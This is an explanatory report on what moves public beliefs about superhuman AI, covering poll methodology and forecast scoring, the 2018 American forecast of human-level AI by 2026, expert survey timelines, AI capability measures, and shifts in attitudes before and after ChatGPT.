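# What moves public beliefs about superhuman AI, and whether those beliefs track evidence

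## What the polls measure and what it means to track evidence

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. For more than a decade, academics, polling firms and think tanks have surveyed people who do not work on AI, mostly in North America and Europe, about whether machines will surpass human intelligence, when that might happen and how dangerous it would be. Politicians, companies and campaigners cite the results when they argue about what the public wants. The surveys can also help to show what changes people's minds about superhuman AI and whether those changes follow the evidence. They need careful interpretation, because polls on AI measure several different things and their results also vary by chance.

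### Five kinds of belief

Most survey questions about AI ask what people think, and few ask what they feel or do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) used a database of 189 public opinion studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% of the questions concerned knowledge and evaluative beliefs, 4% emotions and 7% behaviour. Because "what people think" is such a broad category, it helps to split opinion about superhuman AI into five parts.

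Polls about AI measure five different things. The first is what people believe AI can do now. The monthly German survey MeMo:KI, for example, asked people which tasks AI can perform at all. The second is a person's timeline, meaning their estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. The polling firm YouGov regularly asks Americans whether robots will *ever* surpass human intelligence, but this only partly measures timelines, since someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 both answer yes. The third is perceived danger, and American pollsters have asked about the most extreme version, human extinction, repeatedly since 2023. The fourth is general feeling about AI, such as excitement or nervousness. The fifth is policy preference, meaning what a person wants governments or companies to do.

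People's expectations about AI, their feelings about it and their support for regulating it can move independently. Someone may expect superhuman machines within five years and look forward to them, while someone else may think AI is overrated but want strict rules because of scams. Positive views of AI and nervousness about it can also rise together. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes results from a yearly survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59%, and the share who said those products made them nervous rose by 2 points to 52%. A journalist could accurately report from this survey either that the public is warming to AI or that it is growing more anxious about it.

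### Samples, panels and wording

A repeated cross-sectional survey asks a new sample the same question each time. It measures the net change in a population but doesn't show which individuals changed their minds. If a tenth of the public becomes worried and another tenth stops worrying, the total stays the same. A panel survey questions the same people each time, so researchers can see who changed. However, some members drop out, and answering questions about AI several times may make people start to notice it in the news.

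The other big difference is how people get into the sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. An opt-in sample is made up of volunteers, usually from an online panel that rewards people for taking surveys. Pollsters then set quotas or apply weights so that the volunteers match the population on traits such as age and education. These adjustments correct only for the traits they use. If volunteers use chatbots more than other people of the same age and education, the weighted result will overstate how familiar the public is with AI, and recruiting more volunteers will not help. Of the 112 studies in Dreksler and colleagues' database, 18% used probability samples, 39% adjusted their online samples, and 43% recruited online without quotas or adjustments.

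Opt-in surveys are still useful for studying change. A bias that stays the same from wave to wave cancels out when one result is subtracted from the next, so an opt-in tracker may be a poor guide to the level of a belief and a decent guide to its movement. The real shortage is of trackers. In January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* relies on two recurring YouGov questions, one of which goes back to January 2021, and describes them as among the few sources of their kind. (YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which may be why the stricter reviewers did not count it.)

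A poll's wording matters as much as its sampling. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 28% said the risks were greater, 14% said the benefits were, and 43% said the two were about equal. Without that middle answer, many of the 43% would have had to pick a side, and the same public could have appeared mostly hostile or much more divided. Question order has similar effects. People asked about extinction after six questions about AI-made weapons will already have weapons in mind. Comparisons over time are therefore safest when the wording, answer options and preceding questions stay the same.

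### How big a change has to be

A margin of error of 4 points means that if a pollster repeated the same poll many times, about 95 in 100 results would land within 4 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample and a share near 50%, that takes about 600 respondents. A *change* between two such polls is shakier than either poll, because both carry error. Independent errors add as squares:

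√(4² + 4²) = 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points

If 40% of Americans expect superhuman AI by some date in one poll and 45% do in the next, the 5-point rise is within the margin of sampling error. A rise to 46% would be just outside it. The smaller rise may still be real. Two polls of that size can't settle the question, but several in a row moving in the same direction might.

Panels can detect smaller changes because a person's answers in two waves tend to be similar, so much of the error cancels. If the correlation between waves is 0.6, the threshold falls to 4 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 3.6 points.

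This arithmetic accounts only for chance error. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 2025. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error on a year-to-year change would be below one point, and the 4-point rise in perceived benefit would be well above that. However, Stanford HAI notes that the set of countries in the survey has changed. Adding a couple of countries that are more enthusiastic about AI would raise the global average even if nobody changed their mind.

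### Three tests of whether belief tracks evidence

Suppose a change is real. Whether it fits the evidence can mean three things, and people often pass one test while failing another.

The direction test checks whether beliefs move the way new evidence points. If AI reaches a milestone earlier than people expected, their timelines should get shorter. Someone who had predicted the milestone for that year learns little from it and has no reason to change their timeline. So when a poll shows no change, respondents may have missed the news or already expected it.

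The size test compares how far the public moves with how far informed forecasters move on the same evidence. Forecasters serve as the benchmark because nobody has a formula for how many years a new product should take off a timeline, though they can all be wrong together. Comparing percentage-point changes can also mislead, because people who give the same evidence the same weight will move by different amounts if they start from different beliefs. If a piece of evidence is three times as likely in a world where superhuman AI is near as in one where it is far off, Bayes' rule says it should move someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it is near up 25 points to 75%, but someone who started at 5% up only 9 points, to about 14%.

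The accuracy test compares forecasts with what later happens. It is the hardest test to dispute, but it takes the longest to apply and can reward luck. Someone who has predicted human-level machines "in 2026" since childhood, and has ignored every development since, could be right without tracking the evidence.

The tests suit some of the five kinds of belief better than others. Claims about present abilities can be checked today, and timelines can be checked eventually. The direction and size tests apply to beliefs about danger, but a forecast of extinction can never be scored satisfactorily. Feelings and policy preferences are not true or false in this sense, so one can only ask whether they rest on beliefs that are true or false.

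### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, since a 30% forecast allows for the event happening or not. Ten forecasts are still too few to judge calibration well, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent 30% forecasts will see anything from one to five of them come true about 92% of the time. Calibration on AI questions is even harder to judge because the outcomes are not independent. One burst of progress can bring dozens of milestones forward together, so fifty forecasts about AI may contain much less information than fifty forecasts about unrelated things.

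A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A bad score on one famous event is weak evidence of bad judgment. A forecaster whose 10% forecasts come true exactly one time in ten scores 0.81 on the event that happens, which is much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. But they score 0.01 on each of the other nine, so their average is 0.09, much better than 0.25.

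A poll in which 40% of respondents say something will happen doesn't show that the public gives it a 40% chance. Each of those respondents might be 55% sure or 99% sure, and the rest might still think it has a substantial chance, though less than 50%. Computing a Brier score requires probabilities, which most opinion polls don't collect.

### Two measures of AI progress

Evidence about AI also needs a scale, and two have become common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, much as IQ tests use many separate tasks to estimate a broad ability. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025,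 at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its capabilities index. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Progress had already sped up before then. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting around April 2024. Single scores are less reliable than the trend, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, and old scores can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the OpenAI model a score of 166, while the November newsletter gave it 169.

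The other measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that the humans it timed resemble new hires who don't yet know the project. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI can work unattended. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and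 was inconsistent on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The latest level comes from a second-hand report. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

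The Epoch index offers a rough check on that figure. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's lead of 16 to 19 points over GPT-5 would imply a horizon of between 21 and 32 hours, a little short of a 40-hour week.

The trend in METR's time horizons is again more robust than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

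Both measures lean towards work that a computer can mark, which limits what they imply about superhuman AI. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the Epoch index on real tasks from Epoch's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. The measures are therefore good evidence that AI is improving fast, which is enough for the direction test, but they do not show when AI becomes superhuman and provide little evidence about danger.

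### Before and after

Polls taken before and after a demonstration of AI can show that public belief changed, but not that the demonstration changed it. A demonstration is a product, feat or incident through which people see what AI can do. It is the usual candidate when people compare a chart of AI progress with a chart of opinion and look for the event that moved the public.

A change in belief after an event may not have been caused by it, because belief may have been moving already. If the share of people who expect superhuman AI has risen by 2 points in each of the last four polls, and rises by 2 more after a famous product launch, the launch may have added nothing. Two polls aren't enough to show an existing trend, so earlier waves are very useful. Many other events also happen between polls. Ipsos waves are a year apart, and any year now includes dozens of model releases, a lot of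 news and many people's first months of using a chatbot at work. Pollsters can also create a false before-and-after comparison by commissioning a new question because something alarming has happened, then comparing it with an older question that was worded differently.

Comparing people who heard about an event with people who did not is only a partial remedy, because those who follow AI news differed from everyone else before the event, probably including in their views of AI. Random assignment removes that problem. Researchers show some people a video or an argument, show others something unrelated, and compare the two groups. These experiments are less realistic, however, since watching a video for a few minutes in a survey is a poor substitute for living with the technology for a year.

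## The American public's 2018 forecast of human-level AI by 2026

The general public has made few forecasts of human-level AI, and one of them can now be checked for accuracy. In June 2018, YouGov asked 2,000 American adults how soon machines would outdo people at almost all work. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated from the answers that Americans saw a 50% chance of this by 2026. AI researchers at the time saw a 50% chance by around 2060.

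### How 2,000 answers became one date

Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as machines being able to "perform almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the ...". Their example of such a task was asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent asks. They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as sitting on a jury.

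People then gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They answered in seven bands, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%", or said they did not know. Zhang and Dafoe coded each band at its midpoint. The average answer was 54% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 80% for 2068.

Zhang and Dafoe derived the 2026 date from survey answers about other years. For each respondent, they found the gamma curve (a smooth curve that climbs from 0% at the start towards 100%) that best fitted the person's three answers. They then averaged all the curves, and the average crossed 50% in 2026. A straight line from 0% in June 2018 to 54% in June 2028 would have crossed 50% in September 2027, so the choice of curve shifts the date by about a year. Gamma curves also eventually approach 100%, so they can't represent the view that HLMI will never exist.

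The survey's headline result, a median forecast of a 54% chance by 2028, comes from how Zhang and Dafoe handled people who answered "I don't know." They gave these respondents the average answer, which was 54%, a figure that isn't the midpoint of any of the seven bands. The tables in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* show that 48% of respondents chose the middle band or a lower one and 13% did not know, so the median respondent was someone who had made no forecast. Without those people, the median is 50%.

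The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave somewhat longer timelines. Their average for 2028 was 48%, compared with 55% for everyone else, and their average for 2068 was 69%, compared with 81%. Their forecasts were still much closer to the rest of the public's than to AI researchers', so a technical education doesn't seem to be enough to lead people to the researchers' view.

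### What AI researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median respondent in their survey saw an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050. Their definition of HLMI was fairly easy to meet, since a machine only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. That group typically gave earlier dates than the others.

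Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a much stricter definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they asked 352 machine learning researchers when unaided machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

The higher bar probably doesn't explain why researchers' forecasts were so much later than the public's. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them, which is close to what the public had considered. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. Zhang and Dafoe had already argued that definitions couldn't account for the gap, because Americans in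 a 2017 pilot gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027. But the pilot only asked about AI with the intelligence of an average human, so it was a poor test of how a stricter definition would change the public's forecast.

Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI hardly moved until 2023. The 2022 wave of Grace's survey gave 2060. A year later, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Strangely, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she had run another wave in 2024 and results were coming soon. But in early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still gave 2047 as the latest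 figure from a large expert survey.

These dates are sensitive to wording. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later than 2047 for what sounds like nearly the same event, and about twice the distance between the researchers and the American public. (The public answered only for fixed years, which is the version that makes researchers give later dates. Like for like, the gap between the two groups is probably even wider.)

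In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics, when there would be an even chance of HLMI. The median answer was 2061 among the AI researchers, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. The readers were not representative of any country's public, since about 85% had a degree, only 29% lived in the United States, and all of them had found the survey through an article about an AI that beat top poker players. One would expect such an article to make readers predict earlier dates, but their median was 13 years later than the date the American public gave in 2018.

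The readers also expected more automation of professional jobs than the experts did. In the journal version, Walsh reported that 39% of readers thought economists' work was likely to be automated within two decades, compared with 12% of the experts. For electrical engineers, the figures were 33% and 6%.

| Survey year | Respondents | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people in AI | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
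| 2016 | 352 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2017 | 200 AI researchers | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| 2017 | 548 news readers | Same | 2039 |
| 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Almost all tasks, better than the median human | 2026 |
| 2019 | 289 researchers | Over 90% of tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
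| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Same | 2047 |

### Has it come true?

HLMI as Zhang and Dafoe defined it does not exist in December 2026, mainly because of physical work.

Some parts of the definition are easy to meet. It covers what machines can do, whether or not employers use them. It refers to machines in the plural, so a chatbot, a driverless car and a robot arm can each contribute. And "better than the median human" is a low bar for skilled office work. Current AI models can at least make a good attempt at translating a contract into Japanese, repairing a database or preparing a company's accounts, none of which the median American adult can do. They also have no trouble with a travel agent's questions. On this reading, machines already meet the bar for most work done at a computer.

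The median *professional* is harder to match, and the top models in Hong's test didn't match one. Researchers in 2019 were forecasting performance against paid workers, so even the office-work half of their question remains open.

AI does not meet the "almost all tasks" condition, because a large part of paid work is physical, and the median human is hard to beat at it. Most adults can clean an unfamiliar hotel room, unload a van, cook lunch in someone else's kitchen or help a frail person out of bed. Robots can't yet do these things as well outside controlled settings. Driving is a partial exception, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years.

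Someone who took the question to be about office work, as the travel agent example suggests, could reasonably say that HLMI has arrived. But the public's 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not it has, so neither outcome proves or refutes the forecast. A person who had said 10%, roughly what researchers said in 2016 about their stricter version, would score better than the public if HLMI has not arrived and much worse if it has. Which forecast was better therefore depends on whether HLMI must be able to clean and cook.

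Later dates will be more informative. The public gave HLMI an average chance of 70% by 2038, and if it has not arrived by then, that forecast will score 0.49. Zhang and colleagues also warn that any single cut-off date penalizes near misses, so a person who expects something by 7 July gets a bad score if it happens on 14 July. It might be fairer to compare whose 50% date turns out to be closer. The midpoint between the public's 2026 and the researchers' 2060 is 2043, so the public's date will be closer if HLMI arrives before then.

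There is some reason to expect that. The researchers' forecasts have already moved 13 years toward the public's. Specialists have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. But physical work could delay HLMI for a long time, however good AI becomes at mathematics.

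### Why the public's date was so early

Even if the public does turn out to have been closer, there is little sign that it saw something researchers missed. If it had, one would expect people who knew more about computing to give the earliest dates, but respondents with technical degrees gave later ones. A different sample of the public also showed no special foresight in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours that May. If that horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported for the 50% horizon, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026.

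The answer scale is a more promising explanation. Respondents with no opinion may have picked the middle probability band for the first date offered, which was ten years away. If all 2,000 had done so, the combined forecast would have been about 2028, even if none of them knew anything about AI. If this explanation is right, people should also give middling answers about unrelated events, and they did. Using the same bands, respondents gave an average chance of 49% that weapons of mass destruction would kill large numbers of people within ten years. The averages for all fifteen global risks in the survey, which included natural disasters and harm from AI, were between about 44% and 70%.

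The scale can't fully explain the answers, because the average rose from 54% to 80% as the dates got later. Respondents understood that more time makes HLMI more likely. But each of them answered for all three dates together, which makes it easy to see that the numbers should rise. A better test would give different groups different first dates, say 5 years and 20 years. If the 50% date moved with the first date offered, the scale would explain much of the result.

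Many respondents may also have had only a vague idea of what they were forecasting. An early date was sensible if they were picturing a better Siri. If their idea was vague, we would expect their forecasts to fit poorly with their other beliefs, and there is some evidence of that. The threat to jobs should grow as machines that beat humans at almost every task become more likely. Yet when Zhang and Dafoe asked separate groups whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated in 10, 20 or 50 years, the answers did not differ significantly. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might expect a disruptive decade followed by adjustment. It is at least as plausible that many respondents never connected the two questions.

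Science fiction may have led people to expect human-level AI sooner, but this is harder to test. It has given people vivid images of intelligent machines, and Americans in 2018 associated AI with robots. In the survey, 64% said that social robots use AI, while only 29% said so of Google Translate. If the explanation is right, people who watched more science fiction films should have given earlier dates, but the survey did not ask about films. There is some reason to doubt it, since researchers have presumably seen the same films and plenty of science fiction is set centuries from now.

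The last possibility is that people habitually say "soon" about any futuristic technology. If so, their forecasts would stay the same number of years away as time passed, and they would give earlier dates than experts on most questions. The short timelines Americans gave in the later AIMS surveys fit this explanation, but the 2037 answer on software tasks does not. Americans also don't always give such early dates for human-level AI. In an undated Public First poll, 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

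The question's scale and vagueness probably explain most of the early date, and would have produced much the same answer whatever AI could do in 2018. So if the public's date turns out closer than the experts', that would be mostly luck. The researchers' series of surveys can show whether beliefs move with the evidence, which a single survey can't. Their forecasts started further from the public's date and stayed there for six years while AI improved, then moved sharply in the right direction once chatbots made the progress hard to miss.

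## ChatGPT: beliefs before and after its release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anyone could use it for free and ask it questions in ordinary language, and it gave much of the public a first clear look at what modern AI could do. Three research groups, two American and one Swiss, surveyed the public about AI in 2021 or early 2022 and again in 2023. By the second surveys, Americans were more convinced that human-level AI is possible, but no more in favor of building it. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from ChatGPT, because other major AI news had also broken before each group's second survey.

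### Possible, but no more welcome

The sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena surveyed nearly 500 American adults about AGI in March 2021 and a new sample of nearly 500 in April 2023. They described AGI as a computer system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Respondents said how far they agreed that AGI is possible to build, that it should be built, and that it should have the same rights as a human being.

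Agreement that AGI is possible rose by a statistically significant amount between the study's first survey and its second, in 2023, according to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024). Respondents weakly favoured building it in both surveys, with no significant change. Most opposed giving it human rights, and opposition was stronger in 2023. The three statements ranked in the same order of agreement both times, according to the study's abstract in Seeds of Science.

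With 500 people in each wave, a share near 50% has to change by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. So approval of building AGI may have risen or fallen a little without the survey detecting it.

The bigger problem is that Jones and Skiena changed survey platforms between the two samples. Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so they moved to Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in paid research. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and to 1,099 from a sample that matched the census more closely. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the other group. Prolific users were also more likely to think that sentient AI is possible (41%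 versus 35%). Some of the rise in belief that AGI is possible may therefore come from the change of platform. Nobody knows how much, because Google's respondents had biases of their own.

The switch to Prolific users probably pushed measured approval up, because they saw less risk in AI than the national sample did, and fewer of them (57% against 66%) wanted a ban on developing sentient AI. Measured approval still stayed flat, so approval among Americans in general may well have fallen.

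### What the AIMS survey found

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs a larger survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a different group of 1,169 in April and May 2023. Both samples came from the same panels and matched the census on age, income, education and several other traits. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a change between them needs to be larger than about 4 points to be statistically significant.

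People credited existing AI with slightly more ability after ChatGPT's release. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a 100-point scale, the average rating of how far AIs think analytically rose from 63 to 67, and the rating for having feelings rose from 34 to 37. The share of people who agreed that AI may be harmful to them personally also rose, from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%.

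Most other answers barely changed. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) made 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 and found significant changes in nine. In 2023, 19% of Americans thought that some existing AI was sentient, meaning that it can have good and bad experiences. That share had not changed significantly since 2021, and it was 17% at the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

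### The timelines that seemed to halve

In the most quoted AIMS result, the median American expected sentient AI in ten years when asked in 2021, but in five years when asked in 2023. There are good reasons to distrust this change. One is that the Sentience Institute's 2023 report calls it statistically insignificant, while the institute's later paper calls it significant.

The survey also changed its answer codes. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 the two codes were swapped. Some people will have typed 0 to mean "zero years from now" without reading the instructions closely. The survey counted them as saying "never" in 2021, which removed them from the median, and as saying "already" in 2023, which pulled the median down.

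The rest of the survey supports this suspicion. The share answering "already" to the timeline question changed significantly between the waves, but the share answering yes when asked directly whether any existing AI is sentient did not. If people had really changed their minds, both shares should have changed.

A question about how likely AI was to become sentient within 100 years is a better guide, since it didn't use the codes. The average answer rose from 60% in 2021 to 64% in 2023, a significant but modest increase.

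The sentience results don't measure beliefs about superhuman AI, since a machine could outperform everyone at mathematics and feel nothing. AIMS included questions about AGI and superintelligence only once, in a supplementary survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. Among respondents who didn't answer "never", the median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Sentience Institute's press release, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, says people expect advanced AI "even sooner than they did in 2021", but only the sentience timeline has a 2021 figure for comparison.

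Respondents also probably didn't know what they were forecasting. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) deliberately left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined to see how people responded to the terms alone. By most definitions AGI and human-level AI are about the same thing, but respondents put them three years apart and expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. Their median date for AGI was mid-2025, which was too early by the usual definition. GPT-5, released that August, was still unreliable on two-hour software tasks.

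### Asking for agreement

In the supplementary survey, 63% of those with an opinion supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. Only weeks earlier, Jones and Skiena's respondents had mildly favoured building AGI. Both surveys were of American adults, so one would expect their results to agree.

Part of the explanation is that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. When Anthis and colleagues tested for this, 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed with a version that said "oppose" instead. Those add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both. The difference between AGI in general and AGI that is smarter than humans may also matter, and so may Jones and Skiena's use of Prolific.

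Questions that don't ask people to agree with a statement are more informative. In the AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said its pace was fine and under 3% said it was too slow, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have made Americans impatient for more.

The level of support for a ban is therefore unreliable, but the trend is more useful because the wording stayed the same. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% at the end of 2024. The first 4-point rise is of borderline statistical significance, but the 8-point rise over three years is clearly larger than chance would produce. Support rose as much after spring 2023 as before it, which looks more like a steady rise than a jump caused by one product.

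### Falling acceptance in Switzerland

The Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), has the largest samples of the three. It surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. For each of seven decisions, such as setting an insurance premium, approving a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner, respondents said how acceptable it would be for an AI to decide and how much control humans should have.

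Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The drop in acceptance was statistically significant for four decisions in the paper's summary chart, but five in its text. The rise in demand for human control was statistically significant for five decisions.

University graduates' acceptance stayed roughly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the decisions, but men's fell significantly only for loans.

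These answers concern present-day AI, so they don't directly measure beliefs about superhuman machines. Before the questions, Baumann and colleagues told respondents to leave out "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. The study still shows that an impressive demonstration of AI can be followed by less willingness to let AI decide things.

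Whether that reaction fits the evidence depends on what people had in mind. Banks and insurers were scoring customers with software long before ChatGPT, and that software works quite differently from a chatbot, so a chatbot inventing court cases is weak evidence about a credit model. But someone who expected banks to start using chatbots for these decisions had good reason to become more wary.

### Why the discussion on Twitter soured

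Surveys like these are slow, so many researchers have tried to measure public opinion through social media, where reactions to ChatGPT appeared within hours. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) collected 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users posted about ChatGPT between its release and February 1, 2023. They used an OpenAI model to label each tweet positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched a human's on 87% of a 500-tweet sample. About half the tweets were labeled neutral and 31% were labeled positive.

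They then worked out many users' occupations from their profiles. People whose jobs need programming skills joined the discussion early, and people whose jobs need mathematics were more positive. People whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were less positive. One trigger was a December 10 tweet by a man who had made a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools, to which writers, editors and artists responded angrily.

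Rauchfleisch and colleagues concluded that the discussion became more critical because more sceptical people joined it, not because the early enthusiasts changed their minds. For illustration, suppose 60% of the tweets from 1,000 enthusiasts are positive. Then 1,000 sceptics join, tweeting just as often, and 20% of their tweets are positive. The overall positive share drops from 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Even if everyone warmed to ChatGPT, so that the enthusiasts' share rose to 65% and the sceptics' to 25%, the overall share would still drop to 45%.

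The mechanism is real, but the evidence that it explains the whole shift is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The main evidence is that users who joined later were less positive on average. But someone who joined in late January could only tweet in late January, so if everybody's mood had soured by then, late joiners would look more negative for that reason alone. Separating the two explanations would require following the early users to see whether their own tweets changed.

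The results by country also don't fit the simple explanation. Users in more individualistic countries, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, joined earlier and were more negative. Latecomers from less individualistic countries should therefore have made the discussion more positive, which is the opposite of the effect expected from the users' occupations.

A sentiment chart therefore cannot show by itself whether the public has changed its mind, because it measures the average mood of whoever chose to post that week. An event that brings in new people can change that average even if it persuades nobody. Surveys mostly avoid this problem by drawing a similar mix of people each time, though Jones and Skiena's change of platform raises it on a smaller scale.

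### How much of this was ChatGPT?

None of the three surveys can separate ChatGPT's effects on beliefs from those of other events. The latest of the "before" waves ended in February 2022, more than nine months before the release. That summer Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, a claim directly relevant to the AIMS questions. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also came out in 2022.

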